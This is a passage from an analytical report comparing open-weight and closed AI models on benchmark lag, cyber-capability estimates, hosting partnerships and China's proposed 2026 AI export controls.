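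The method is sensitive to small differences in score, because the best closed score rises in steps. The six-month figure is correct for the score Ergo got, but another point or two might have put Ergo just above Fable 5. The calculation would then have matched it to the next closed model to pass that level, which was Fable 5.1 at the latest, so Ergo's lag at release could have been as short as 91 days instead of 175.

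The length of a lag also depends on how fast closed models were improving. The 14 points between Ergo and K3.1 Pro correspond to 84 days, while the 31 points between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2, which led on 3 December with 368 points, correspond to 93 days. Closed models apparently improved about twice as fast in the autumn as in the summer, so a three-month lag in December meant a larger difference in ability than in September.

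Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. His figures compare models the public could use, which is what matters to a customer, but they may understate how far ahead the closed labs were in research.

### Why other estimates are longer

Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap in cybersecurity was about twice as long as Raschka's figure for Kimi. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking tests, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

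The difference is partly due to timing, since K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public and the two calculations therefore concern different Chinese models. The lag also depends on the subject. In hacking, it was two to three months longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI had found on its general index, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models and found an intermediate lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

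Distillation may be one reason Chinese models were weaker at hacking. The Decoder suggested in the summer that Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks fit the accusation that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable. American labs restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity, so a developer that trained on their answers would collect plenty of good programming but few working attacks. This explanation is plausible, but the results don't prove copying, because a lab that concentrated on ordinary programming would produce the same pattern. K3.1 Pro's jump from 33.3% to 81% on Moonshot's test suggests that more training can remove much of the weakness, whatever caused it.

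General estimates also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests, which developers can train for, and eight to ten months on private ones.

Amazon's results vary widely with the choice of test. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on DeepSWE, a public test, but scored 13.1 to Fable 5.2's 72.6 on Amazon's private Ultra Long Horizon tasks. K3.1 Pro also got only half of Fable 5.2's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, which Amazon lists as public, so keeping the questions private can't explain all of the difference. Long tasks and scientific work seem to be harder for the open models whether the test is public or private.

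Easy tests understate the gap. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Beam scored 81.9 and Fable 5.2 scored 84.4, but the rest of Amazon's results show a wider gap between the two models.

When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index on 27 October, the measured gap between the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best closed one grew from three points to 12. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's weights but had not yet done so. Among models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 had the highest score, 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic sells for simpler work. Moonshot published Kimi's weights a week later, which reduced the gap for downloadable models from 26 points to 12.

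Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far the best Chinese model trailed in general ability in December. A company that wants an open-weight model for long unsupervised projects or scientific research will probably face a longer lag.

The American lag behind China seems to have shortened. In early October, Beam roughly matched GLM-5.2, which was then about four months old. In December, Ergo was a little under three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. The two figures were calculated with different methods, and the improvement came from Amazon, which had not taken part in the October releases.

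### Partnerships and use

Hosting deals and partnerships are easy to announce and are weak evidence of how much a model is used. Ergo was available on its first day through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Customers can also download it and run it with SGLang or vLLM, two popular serving engines, though TechCrunch wrote that it was unclear how easy this would be at first. Ergo's smallest version takes 626 gigabytes, more than twice as much as Beam's smallest version.

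Reflection's agreements with two US government departments and Shinsegae predate Beam, so they aren't evidence that anyone has used the model in practice. Booz Allen's favorable report on Mistral Large 4 is better evidence of use because it describes Booz Allen's own tests, but it doesn't show that the company relies on the model.

Vercel's traffic data can't show whether Western open-weight models have narrowed the gap, because its open-weight share counts only models from Chinese developers. If customers moved from DeepSeek to Beam or Ergo, the published share would fall.

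### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October, China proposed controls on its own companies' AI exports, after a summer in which Washington had debated whether to keep Chinese models out. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

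The exemption protects companies that already use Kimi or Qwen, since nobody could recall those weights anyway. But if the final rules cover unreleased models, even a simplified licence would let an official delay or refuse a model's release. Companies could then lose access to updates, as Sam Bresnick of CSET had warned.

The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' access to them through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese lab that could not get a licence could therefore keep selling access to its model from servers in China while withholding the weights. That would suit Beijing if it wanted revenue and influence without giving away the technology, but it would remove the main reason a foreign bank or hospital chooses an open-weight model.

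So far the proposal has not stopped major releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the proposal, on the date it had promised.
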